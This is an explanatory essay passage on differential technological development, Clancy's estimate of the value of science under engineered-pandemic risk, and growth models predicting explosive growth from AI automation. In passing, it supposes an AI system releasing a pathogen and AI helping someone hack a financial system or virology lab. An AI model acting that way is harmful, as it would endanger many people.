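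The number of actors matters because one may be enough to cause harm. If twenty laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish a dangerous method, the chance that at least one publishes it is 64%. Sandberg points out that the same effect helps protective research. If twenty funders each have a 5% chance of backing a useful vaccine project, the chance that at least one backs it is also 64%. This is a good reason to expect more from speeding up protective technology than from slowing dangerous technology.

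Nielsen nevertheless thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. A lock on a front door won't stop a determined burglar, but it is still worth having. For differential development, a restriction has to last only until the defences are ready. Nielsen's example is ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. In 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China, and similar restrictions were still in force in 2024. He thinks a competitor might need well over a decade to catch up.

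Rules can also go out of date quickly. SB 1047, a California bill that never became law, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also expects governments to exempt their militaries from AI safety rules, even though he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

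The United States has tried to slow research that makes dangerous viruses more transmissible or more deadly. In 2014 it paused federal funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, and in 2017 it lifted the pause and introduced a new review process. The pause did not cover privately funded or foreign laboratories. Three years without a catastrophe are very little evidence of whether the pause reduced the risk, and the record on nuclear war has the same limitation. Sandberg proposes instead to develop vaccines against the whole class of viruses under study and to build weaknesses into the modified ones.

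AI companies can help protective work come before misuse by controlling who uses a new model first. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for about nine months while outside researchers studied misuse and ways to detect machine-written text. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. This may be because the precaution worked or because the model was never very dangerous.

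The people who maintain widely used programs are the obvious first users of a model that can find flaws in software. Their head start reduces risk only if they fix the flaws, and everyone else installs the fixes, before attackers get an equally good model. Available defences may also go unused. The American government ordered code locks for its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but the armed forces resented them and took years to implement them. According to one account that Sandberg cites, officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

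## Clancy's estimate: the value of faster science when it makes engineered pandemics likelier

The hazard rates in the models so far were mostly assumptions. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), Matt Clancy estimates both the danger from engineered pandemics and the benefits of the research that makes them more likely. Clancy, then a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asks whether the world would be better off if a philanthropist paid for reforms that make science more productive.

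### A year without science

Clancy compares a world in which science continues as normal with one in which it pauses for a year. The difference in total welfare is the value of a year of science. He assumes speeding science up by a year would be worth about as much.

In Clancy's model, science makes people richer and healthier, but it also eventually lets small groups design viruses deadlier than any in nature. From then on, everyone faces an extra chance of death each year, d. Clancy calls this period the time of perils, although he means only the biological danger. He expects it to start around 2038, and pausing science for a year would delay it by a year.

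The benefits of science take much longer to arrive than the danger. Clancy estimates that a discovery takes about 20 years to become useful technology in the leading countries and another 54 to reach the average person in the world, while an engineered virus could spread everywhere within months. So in the model, a pause in science begins to delay the danger after 15 years but doesn't affect incomes or health until after 74.

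Clancy explains the trade-off with a family. A child is born just as the dangerous period begins, and research done beforehand will benefit the grandchild. An extra year of science exposes the child to the risk d for one more year. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected cost is 2d lifetimes. The grandchild's lifetime welfare rises by a fraction x because of higher income and by a fraction y because of better health. Science is worth having if

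2d < x + y.

Clancy puts x at 0.125% and y at 0.261%, so the two sides are equal when d is about 0.19% a year.

Clancy assumes that technological progress raises incomes by 1% a year. About a quarter of patents cite scientific papers directly, and many others build on patents that do, so he judges that a one-year pause in science would cut one year's growth by a quarter, leaving incomes permanently 0.25% lower. He also credits science with 56% of the rise in life expectancy, or about ten weeks of extra life for each year of research.

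Welfare in the model is 2 plus the natural logarithm of income relative to today's. This is CRRA utility with gamma at 1, and it makes a year of life today worth two years' consumption. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, it is worth about four. Using four in the family example would lower the break-even risk only slightly, to 0.16%.

Clancy also discounts the future at 2% a year. He does this because he assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer help predict what science will do, not because of impatience. Transformative AI accounts for 1.6 percentage points of this. The chance that no such change happens within 74 years is 22%, so the benefits of science get less than a quarter of their full weight when they begin.

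### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Clancy's estimate of the danger comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and 80 experts, including 14 specialists in biological risk. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally saw other teams' arguments, and they could revise their forecasts at each stage. The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Because nobody can check forecasts about 2100 for a long time, it also rewarded some participants for predicting the others' forecasts.

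The table gives each group's median forecast for engineered pathogens, as reported by Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| An engineered pathogen kills at least 10% within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.01% | 1% |

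The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of less than three for the smallest disaster and by a factor of a hundred for extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after months of argument, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

The extinction forecasts matter most to Clancy's answer and have the weakest basis. The organisers feared that a debate about how to kill most of humanity would spread dangerous ideas, so they kept the last two questions out of the tournament and asked them only in surveys before and after it. Only seven biological risk experts completed the final survey, and the 1% is their median answer. Williams adds that eight of the original 14 experts were graduate students, and that the group does not represent the field, partly because the institute had looked for people interested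 in existential risk.

The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. They gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2050, yet their median forecast for how many bioweapon attacks would kill more than 100,000 people by then was zero. Williams suggests that they may have been thinking of routes other than bioweapon attacks, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen, or may not have connected the two questions.

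To turn the forecasts into a death rate, Clancy assumes that a pandemic killing between 1% and 10% of humanity kills 2% on average, and that a worse one that humanity survives kills 20%. The extra risk of death in the dangerous period is then 0.0021% a year on the superforecasters' estimates and 0.0385% on the experts'. With today's population, that is about 170,000 expected deaths a year on the superforecasters' estimates and 3.1 million on the experts'. By comparison, COVID-19 killed about 10 million people in 2021. More than half of the experts' figure comes from the small chance that everyone dies.

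### The result for ordinary mortality

Clancy solves two versions of the model. In the simple one, a year's pause permanently slows population growth, and the people who are never born count as a loss. In the more realistic one, which he prefers, the number of births stays fixed and further gains in life expectancy get harder.

Clancy expresses his results as how much good a dollar spent on science does compared with giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

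| Extra risk of death per year | Simple version | Realistic version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 331 times | 69 times |
| 0.0021% (superforecasters) | 326 times | 68 times |
| 0.0385% (experts) | 239 times | 48 times |

By the experts' estimates, the danger cancels almost a third of the value of science. The break-even point, where the danger would cancel all of that value, is an extra risk of about 0.15% a year in the simple version and 0.13% in the realistic one. The lower figure is equivalent to more than 10 million deaths a year, over three times the number implied by the experts' forecasts and about sixty times the number implied by the superforecasters'. If the danger began next year rather than in 15 years, the break-even risk in the simple version would fall only from 0.15% to 0.13%.

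The model's estimate of the value of science is so high because an extra year of science adds one year of danger but benefits many generations. The result therefore depends on benefits to people not yet born. With a 74-year delay, most people alive today would face the extra danger and die before the benefits arrived. If only their interests counted, the model would slightly favour a pause, even on the superforecasters' estimates. In Bostrom's argument about superintelligence, by contrast, people now alive have the most to gain from speed. The 74-year delay is a simplification, and Clancy acknowledges that some benefits would come much sooner.

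### The result when humanity might die out

These figures treat extinction as a very large number of deaths. They leave out everything that would have happened after the present era, by which Clancy means the period before transformative AI or some other upheaval. He therefore adds a further cost, approximately

(annual chance of extinction) × (value of the future after the present era).

Clancy measures the value of the future in years of the world's present welfare. In the realistic version, a year of science is worth about 0.03 of such a year, or 11 days. The superforecasters' estimates imply an extinction risk of 0.00016% a year during the dangerous period, so faster science is harmful only if the future is worth more than about 19,000 years of present welfare (0.03 / 0.0000016). The experts' estimates imply a risk of 0.023% a year, which lowers the threshold to about 95 years. In the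 simple version, the thresholds are about 91,000 and 470 years.

Whether the future is worth that much depends largely on the discount rate. If today's population lived on indefinitely, with incomes growing by 1% a year, that future would be worth 95 years of present welfare at a discount rate of 1.4%, and 19,000 years at 0.05%. American government guidance from 2023 recommended 1.1% for the very long run. At that rate, pausing science is better than continuing it on the experts' figures, but not on the superforecasters'. Someone who does not discount at all could favour a pause on either set of figures.

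Clancy thinks there is a three in four chance that the superforecasters are nearer the truth. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. Participants who worried most about AI also put the odds of a catastrophe from asteroids and other natural causes at 0.14%, against 0.01% for those who worried least, which looks more like general pessimism than knowledge. Experts have also overestimated the number of biological attacks before. A group of them gave probabilities in a 2014 report that added up to between 1.2 and 5.4 attacks over 2013–2022, and Clancy counts one.

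Even if the experts are right about the danger, Clancy sees a 50% chance that scientists have already made the discoveries that will cause it, so a pause would come too late. He also sees a 50% chance that faster science would help end the danger. Multiplying these together leaves a chance of about 6% that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

Clancy recognises that the 6% does not settle whether faster science is worth the risk, because the loss could be enormous. Multiplying the experts' extinction risk by 6% gives about 0.0014% a year, which would make science harmful if the future is worth more than roughly 2,000 years of present welfare. This rough figure leaves out the cases in which science lowers the risk. Clancy chooses not to do such a calculation because he distrusts models this far from historical experience. He recommends treating faster science and lower biological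 risk as separate goals, each with its own policies.

### How the forecasts have fared

The participants made their forecasts in 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off on the cost of clean hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

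Overall the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. Participants who did well on these questions were no more likely to hold any particular view about long-run risk. These results weaken Clancy's argument from track records, but they don't show that the experts are right about pandemics. The next batch of answers is due in 2030.

The mistakes about AI matter because AI could give many more people the skills to make a pathogen. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a later study by the same institute, asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting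 test. The study also found that screening orders for synthetic DNA and adding safeguards to AI models could bring the risk almost back to 0.3%.

A fivefold increase threatens Clancy's conclusion less than its size suggests, because the events are much smaller than the ones that drive his results. The additional 1.2 percentage points would reach his break-even death rate only if each epidemic killed almost 900 million people on average. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI helped many more science graduates to make viruses as complex as influenza and to plan attacks, the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. The break-even rate is nearly 900 times higher. The estimate covers only one kind of attacker, and the damage would be greater if AI also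 helped to discover new viruses.

Clancy's conclusion about ordinary mortality therefore still holds by a wide margin under these newer estimates. The estimates do not cover extinction, where his answer is most easily overturned. However, they make it more plausible that a pause in biology would come too late, because much of the added danger comes from AI helping people use existing knowledge. If a pause would come too late, science does not bring the danger forward, and its returns in Clancy's model are positive however severe the danger is.

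### If science could also end the danger

In Clancy's main model, science brings the dangerous period closer but cannot end it. The period ends only when the world is transformed, which has a 2% chance of happening each year whatever scientists do, so an extra year of science always adds a year of danger.

Clancy also considers whether better science could make the period less dangerous. The period lasts about 50 years on average, so one more year adds about 2% to the total extinction risk. To compensate, the extra science would have to cut the annual extinction risk by about 2%. For comparison, he estimates that a year of science cuts ordinary mortality by only 0.26%.

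Clancy thinks science might end the danger altogether, since researchers respond quickly to a crisis. About 5% of scientific papers published after May 2020 dealt with COVID-19. The experts' forecasts also imply that the annual chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity will fall from 0.41% in 2030–2050 to 0.13% in the following half-century, even if AI does not transform the world. The superforecasters' forecasts imply a smaller fall, from 0.06% to 0.05%. A crisis response is useful only if humanity survives the first such pandemic, which both groups think is very likely.

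Clancy argues that if science does end the danger, faster science shortens the time spent in it, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. He gives no figures for this effect, but a simple calculation with his inputs shows how much it could matter. Suppose the danger starts in 15 years, and science either cannot end it or ends it 50 years after it starts. In both cases, there is also a 2% chance each year of a transformation that ends the danger or prevents it from starting.

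| Change in science | Expected years of danger if science cannot end it | Expected years of danger if science ends it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 23.2 |
| One extra year of science, once | 37.3 | 23.7 |
| Science 10% faster from now on | 37.6 | 22.6 |

Clancy's comparison measures the effect of a single extra year of science, which still adds danger in the last column. The extra year brings the start and end of the dangerous period forward equally, so the period is just as long but comes earlier, when there has been less time for a transformation to prevent it. The added exposure is about a third smaller than if science could not end the danger.

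A lasting acceleration does shorten the period from 50 years to about 45, so expected exposure falls. Extinction risk then becomes a reason for faster science, and that reason is stronger the more someone values the distant future.

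## How advanced AI could speed up economic growth: the models

Clancy's estimate and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation both take the growth rate of technology as given, but advanced AI might change it a great deal. Economists in this field call growth explosive when the world economy grows by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times recent rates. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, find that standard growth models generally predict explosive growth once AI can do most or all of the work that people do. Understanding why they predict it, and why many economists still doubt it, requires knowing what limits growth now.

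### Why steady growth needs ever more researchers

A production function is an equation that turns an economy's inputs into its output. A common one is

Y = A × K^m × L^(1 − m).

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and software), L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. The exponent m is capital's share of the work. In competitive markets, it is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. That share was about a third in the United States between 1950 and 2000.

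If the numbers of workers and machines both double, output doubles and the average person is no richer. Adding machines alone helps less and less, because each worker can use only so many. Lasting growth in income per person therefore has to come from A. When A rises, people invest part of the extra output in more machines, which raises output further. In the long run, a 1% rise in A raises output per person by 1/(1 − m)%, or 1.5% when m is a third.

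Technology improves through new ideas, and ideas differ from other goods because everyone can use the same one at once. A second surgeon needs a second scalpel, but a billion people can benefit from a single vaccine design. Living standards thus depend on the total number of ideas, and that depends on how many people have looked for them. The idea production function puts this into an equation:

new technology per year = c × R^λ × A^φ.

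R is research effort and c is a constant. λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work. φ (phi) is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if the easy discoveries have already gone. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

c × R^λ / A^(1 − φ).

As long as φ is below 1, the bottom of this fraction rises as technology advances, so the same research effort produces a smaller and smaller percentage improvement. For growth to stay constant, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^(1 − φ). In the long run, then,

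growth rate of technology = r × growth rate of research effort, where r = λ / (1 − φ).

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and his fellow economist Christopher Tonetti set λ at 1 and φ at −2, following a 2020 study of research productivity. These values make r one third. Each time technology doubles, the next 1% improvement takes eight times as much research effort. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 1.3% and income per person by 2%. If the number of researchers stopped rising, technology would continue to improve, but after a century its growth rate would have fallen from 1.3% a year to less than 0.3%.

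Computer chips show the same pattern. The number of transistors on a chip has grown by about 35% a year for decades, but only because the effective number of researchers working on chips has risen many times over. In the talk slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) calls this the "Red Queen Theory", in which people have to run faster and faster just to stay in the same place.

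For a while, a society can increase its number of researchers faster than its population by educating more people and moving more of them into research. But eventually growth depends on population, which is rising slowly in most rich countries and falling in some. AI could remove this limit by doing the research itself.

### When output buys researchers

If computers can do research, a laboratory can buy as much research effort as it can afford. Research effort (R) then rises with output instead of population. Better technology raises output, higher output pays for more research, and more research improves technology further.

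This loop does not guarantee that growth speeds up. A 1% increase in output pays for 1% more research effort, which eventually raises technology by r%. With the extra capital that follows, this raises output by r/(1 − m)%. Growth accelerates only if each trip round the loop yields more than the one before, which means that

r / (1 − m) > 1.

When r and m are both a third, the left side is 0.5. An initial 1% boost to output leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on. These boosts shrink toward zero and add up to 2%, double the initial boost. But m rises as machines take over more of the work. If r stays at a third, each round is larger than the last once m passes two thirds. When m is 0.8, for example, the left side is 1.67.

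The following table compares two economies with a fixed population. Both start with output growing by 2% a year, and capital grows at the same rate as output.

| Years from now | m = 1/3: output, compared with today | m = 1/3: growth per year | m = 0.8: output, compared with today | m = 0.8: growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 | 2% |
| 50 | 2 times | 1% | 3.6 times | 3.3% |
| 100 | 3 times | 0.7% | 56 times | 10% |
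| 120 | 3.4 times | 0.6% | 3,125 times | 50% |
| 125 | 3.5 times | 0.6% | No limit | No limit |

The economy with m at 0.8 looks fairly ordinary for its first half-century, but its output becomes infinite in year 125. Economists call this rise without limit in finite time a singularity. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equations must stop applying before then. Growth in the last few years of the table is also too fast, because nobody could build machines quickly enough to keep pace with 50% growth. Still, growth can accelerate enormously even when ideas keep getting harder to find and people still do a fifth of the work.

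### Automating one task at a time

The production function above assumes that, with enough capital, an economy could make up for any shortage of workers. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) drops this assumption. It divides production into many tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and treats automation as machines taking over tasks from people.

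How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At an elasticity of zero, substitution is impossible. For example, a car needs an engine, and no number of spare wheels will replace it. If only one task improves without limit, output has no ceiling at an elasticity of 1, as in the function above, but it does have one at an elasticity below 1, because every task is essential.

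An elasticity below 1 produces Baumol's cost disease, named after William Baumol. A string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker makes far more goods per hour. Since musicians could work elsewhere, their pay has to rise with everyone else's, and concerts become expensive compared with manufactured goods. More generally, as the things that improve quickly become cheap, a larger share of people's spending goes to the things that improve slowly. Aghion and his co-authors conclude that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

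Their model could explain why American growth has stayed close to 2% a year through more than a century of automation. Suppose people do half of all tasks, and machines take over 2% of that half in a year. The same workers now have about 2% more time for each task they still do. If machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks every year, this gain repeats, and income can rise at a steady rate even when people do only a tiny fraction of tasks. For growth to speed up, machines must take over a larger share of the remaining tasks each year, or take over all of them.

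Aghion and his co-authors describe two kinds of singularity. In a Type I singularity, the growth rate rises without limit but output remains finite at every date. This could happen if machines did all the production while human researchers kept improving technology by 2% a year, since the growth rate would then double roughly every 35 years. In a Type II singularity, output becomes infinite in finite time. This could happen if machines also did the research. When m is 1, r/(1 − m) has no limit, so any positive r is enough, however hard ideas are to find. They also show that when the elasticity is 1, partial automation is enough for a Type II singularity under a condition similar to the one above. Their results depend mainly on whether people permanently keep doing any essential task.

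### Weak links: why free software adds only 2%

Jones and Tonetti call essential tasks that are hard to improve "weak links". They ask what would happen if some part of the economy became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. If that part now accounts for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of one half, the exponent is 1 and the factor is simply 1/(1 − s).

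Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would make Americans only about 2% richer. Similarly, removing a 2-minute toll stop from a 100-minute trip would let a driver make only about 2% more trips.

| Share of the economy that becomes free | Output if elasticity is 0.3 | Output if elasticity is 0.5 | Output if elasticity is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
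| One third (half of all paid work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use one third of the economy to represent work that people could do remotely on a computer. At their preferred elasticity of substitution of 0.3, infinite productivity in all of that work would raise output by less than a fifth. At an elasticity of 1, infinite productivity in the software industry alone would make output infinite.

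The history of computing is consistent with a low elasticity. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Computers' share of American income has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3%, because their prices dropped faster than their use grew.

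The 2% figure leaves out any research that free software would speed up and any further automation it would make possible, so it isn't a forecast of what AI programmers will do for the economy. It also counts only the tasks that software does now. If an AI system learned to do a nurse's paperwork, part of nursing would become free too, and s would be larger. The formula is good evidence against the idea that one very good technology must transform the whole economy, but it can't show how many tasks AI will do.

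Research also has weak links. A computer can do a huge calculation in an instant, but as Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, people still have to decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. If they remain slow at this, the loop from output to research to technology will be weaker than the simple condition implies.

### Machines that build machines

Transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task without human help, would remove all the human weak links. Trammell and Korinek (2023) survey economic models of its effects in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and find that automating production speeds up growth more reliably than automating research.

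When machines can do all the work, including making more machines, capital no longer suffers from a shortage of workers. It then grows at a rate of

(share of output invested) × (yearly output per unit of capital) − (share of capital that wears out each year).

Suppose production is fully automated and people invest 20% of output. If each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year, as it roughly does today, and 5% of capital wears out each year, the economy grows 3% a year. Full automation would therefore not bring dramatic growth if machines were no more productive than today's. If each dollar of capital produced a dollar of output a year, growth would be 15%, and if people also invested 40% of output, it would be 35%. Trammell and Korinek expect fast growth because the machines would be productive and companies would have strong reasons to improve them. If research keeps raising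 output per dollar of capital, growth accelerates.

Automating research alone is less certain to have this effect. It speeds up growth if many AI researchers can usefully work in parallel. If some steps in research must happen one after another, or if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, growth may stay moderate. People would also still be the bottleneck in producing everything else.

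Natural resources might limit growth even without human weak links. Trammell and Korinek point out that resources now account for less than 5% of income, and that sunlight delivers energy to the Earth more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. In one version of their model, land keeps a fixed 5% share of income, and transformative AI raises capital's share from 33% to 95%. If technology improves by 1% a year, output growth rises from 1.5% a year to 20% and stays there. Land prevents a singularity but still allows very fast growth. This result depends on land's share staying small. If land were a weak link, its share would rise towards 100% as machines became plentiful, and growth would eventually stall.

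Full automation might arrive even without a breakthrough that makes robots cheap. Suppose a robot that can do everything a worker does costs 20 times as much as the worker. If wages grow by 2% a year and the robot's cost stays the same, the robot becomes competitive after about 150 years. Trammell and Korinek infer that if such robots are possible at any price, rapid growth will probably come at some point, though not necessarily soon.

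The effect on wages is much less clear. Robots with slightly different abilities from people could raise average wages, as immigrants with different skills can. But if building robots became more profitable than building tools for human workers, wages could fall while output rose sharply.

### Hardware, software and growth at the speed of computers

Jakub Growiec, an economist in Warsaw, and his co-authors divide production differently, into hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, which supplies the instructions. Muscles, ovens and trucks are hardware, while a cook's judgement, a recipe and a computer program are software. Every product needs both, and neither can replace the other, but within each category machines can replace people.

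The industrial revolution replaced human muscle with engines, but people still supplied most of the instructions. Machines and people were complements, so growth depended on making human minds more productive. If AI can supply every instruction, that limit disappears. A program costs almost nothing to copy and can run on every available computer, so doubling the number of computers and robots doubles both the actions and the instructions. Output then grows as fast as people and machines can build computers and robots.

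*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Growiec and Klaus Prettner, puts this rate at 20–30% a year, the historical pace of Moore's law. At 25% a year, output doubles about every three years, compared with about every 23 years at 3%. Growth is very fast but does not keep accelerating. Growiec and Prettner do not consider a true singularity physically possible. They expect the economy's growth rate to catch up with that of general-purpose computers and robots, not that of the computing power companies use to train their best AI models, which has grown much faster.

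The 20–30% figure comes from extending a past trend. Growiec and Prettner assume that there will be enough energy and everything else that computers need. They acknowledge that power grids, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation could slow growth, and that AI-designed chips or fusion power could speed it up. Another weakness is that Moore's law describes chips, but robots also need motors and metal, whose prices have not fallen nearly as fast.

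### How soon do the last human tasks disappear?

If output explodes only once machines can do nearly everything, the timing depends largely on how long the last tasks take to automate. Jones and Tonetti try to work this out with a model in which automation speeds up research. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research.

They calculate that machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks, the country would have lost 87% of its productivity growth, because weak links would soon have limited the gains from better machines. But these figures depend on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines did in each decade. If automation was half as fast as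 those estimates imply, the 3.6 points would fall to 0.1.

Their condition for accelerating growth extends the earlier one:

r × [a + b × m / (1 − m)] > 1.

Here a measures how strongly new ideas improve people at their tasks, and b measures the same for machines. If both are 1, the left side is r/(1 − m), as before. Jones and Tonetti set a at only 0.5, since people improve slowly. They try two values of b. If machines keep improving as they have in private business generally, b is about 4 and the left side is 0.95. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, b is about 10 and the left side is 2.06.

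At 0.95, growth does not explode. With the population rising by 1% a year, growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but it rises so slowly that it reaches only 2.5% in 2075. Incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than on the old trend. The eventual rate is also very sensitive to the inputs. If the left side were 0.90, growth would settle at 9%.

At 2.06, incomes become infinite around 2060. In slides for a talk with the same title as the 2026 paper on AI and the economic future, Jones (2026) gives newer figures of about 7% growth in 2030 and 13% in 2040. Jones and Tonetti regard this as an extreme case. It starts with growth of more than 4% a year, about twice the actual American rate.

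These results assume that people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If 3% of tasks stay with people for ever, growth eventually drops to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. If machines can take over every task, growth explodes. In the version based on past automation, however, the three futures look almost identical for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from ordinary economic data today which one is coming.

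*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on the investment blog Bayesian Investor, accepts most of this model but predicts a very different outcome. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to match human workers by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. The post considers it a mistake to extend a century-long trend in single-purpose machines to systems that learn many tasks at once. The prediction about robots is a guess, but most of the disagreement is about when robots will be able to do jobs like rewiring a house or caring for a patient with dementia. People who accept Jones and Tonetti's equations, and even their elasticity, can still predict very different growth if they disagree about that timing.

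Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, turn this disagreement into an explicit assumption. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can perform every task people can. The model ranks tasks by complexity, and machines take over increasingly complex ones as technology advances. If there is a most complex task that people can do, machines eventually reach it and automation is complete. If there is always a large enough supply of more complex work, people never run out of jobs and wages can rise for ever.

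Full automation takes 20 years in their baseline AGI scenario and 5 in their aggressive one. In both, growth rises sharply and wages eventually collapse as machines become perfect substitutes for people. Wages can also fall before automation is complete, if machines take over tasks faster than investment creates the capital that displaced workers need in their new jobs. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), in which Korinek summarises the scenarios, explains that they chose the two timelines to match the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimates of when AGI might arrive. The model therefore shows what would happen to output and wages if Hinton were right, but it provides no evidence that he is.

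### Feedback between fields of research

The models discussed so far mostly treat technology as a single quantity. But advances in one field help others, and AI companies already use AI to do AI research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with several research sectors to examine when such links are strong enough to make growth explode.

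A simplified example shows why the links between fields matter. Suppose that software and chip design each improve by 0.6% for every 1% increase in research effort. If better software adds only to software research, a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and progress fades. The same would happen with chips alone. Now suppose that AI does the research in both fields, and that better software and better chips each add to the effort in both. A 1% improvement in each field then raises effort in both by about 2%, which leads to a further improvement of 1.2% in each, then 1.44%, and growth becomes explosive.

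Davidson and colleagues call this a technological feedback loop. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

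Six years is much shorter than the more than three decades in Jones and Tonetti's most extreme case. Weak links alone do not explain the difference, because Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti base the speed of automation on the past, whereas Davidson and colleagues start their simulation with an entire field of research already automated. The six years therefore begin once that field is automated, so someone who thinks AI is far from automating all software research can accept the calculation without expecting a singularity soon. The simulation also assumes that trends in AI progress will still hold once AI does the work.

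The research group Epoch AI built a model to predict when automation will happen instead of assuming a date. *GATE* (2025) is an integrated assessment model that links the economy to AI development, as climate economists' models of this kind link it to the climate. In GATE, investment pays for computer chips and for research that makes chips and AI software more efficient. Together these determine AI developers' effective computing power, which determines which tasks AI can do. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in chips and research.

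Two features make Epoch's model more realistic than a simple feedback loop. First, investors look ahead when choosing how much to spend, so the prospect of valuable AI can trigger huge investment before the AI exists. Second, rapid expansion is expensive, because nobody can build ten times as many chip factories in a year at the usual cost per factory. These adjustment costs delay growth even when investors are eager.

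The result depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to automate each task. If effective computing power keeps growing tenfold every two years, and full automation needs a thousand times more of it than the modeller assumed, full automation arrives six years later. If some tasks cannot be automated with any amount of computing power, it never arrives. Epoch lets users change such assumptions in an online version of the model, which makes the model more useful for learning what a forecast depends on than for choosing a forecast.

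The dangers of AI could arrive quickly even if output grows slowly. Jones argues that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing its risks forward, because damage to one link can break the whole chain. An AI system that is superhuman only at software engineering might add little to total output but still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people spend more on safety largely because growth has made them richer. If AI creates new dangers within a few years but takes decades to make people much richer, the extra spending may come too late.

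## The evidence on whether AI will cause explosive growth

In one version of Jones and Tonetti's model, an economy heading for explosive growth looks almost the same for 75 years as one that isn't. We therefore can't learn soon from ordinary growth figures whether AI will cause explosive growth. Forecasters have turned instead to long-run history, measurements of research and interest rates on government bonds.

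### Forecasts and the AI they assumed

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated a roughly 30% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. He also thought it quite plausible that growth would fade as the number of researchers stops rising.

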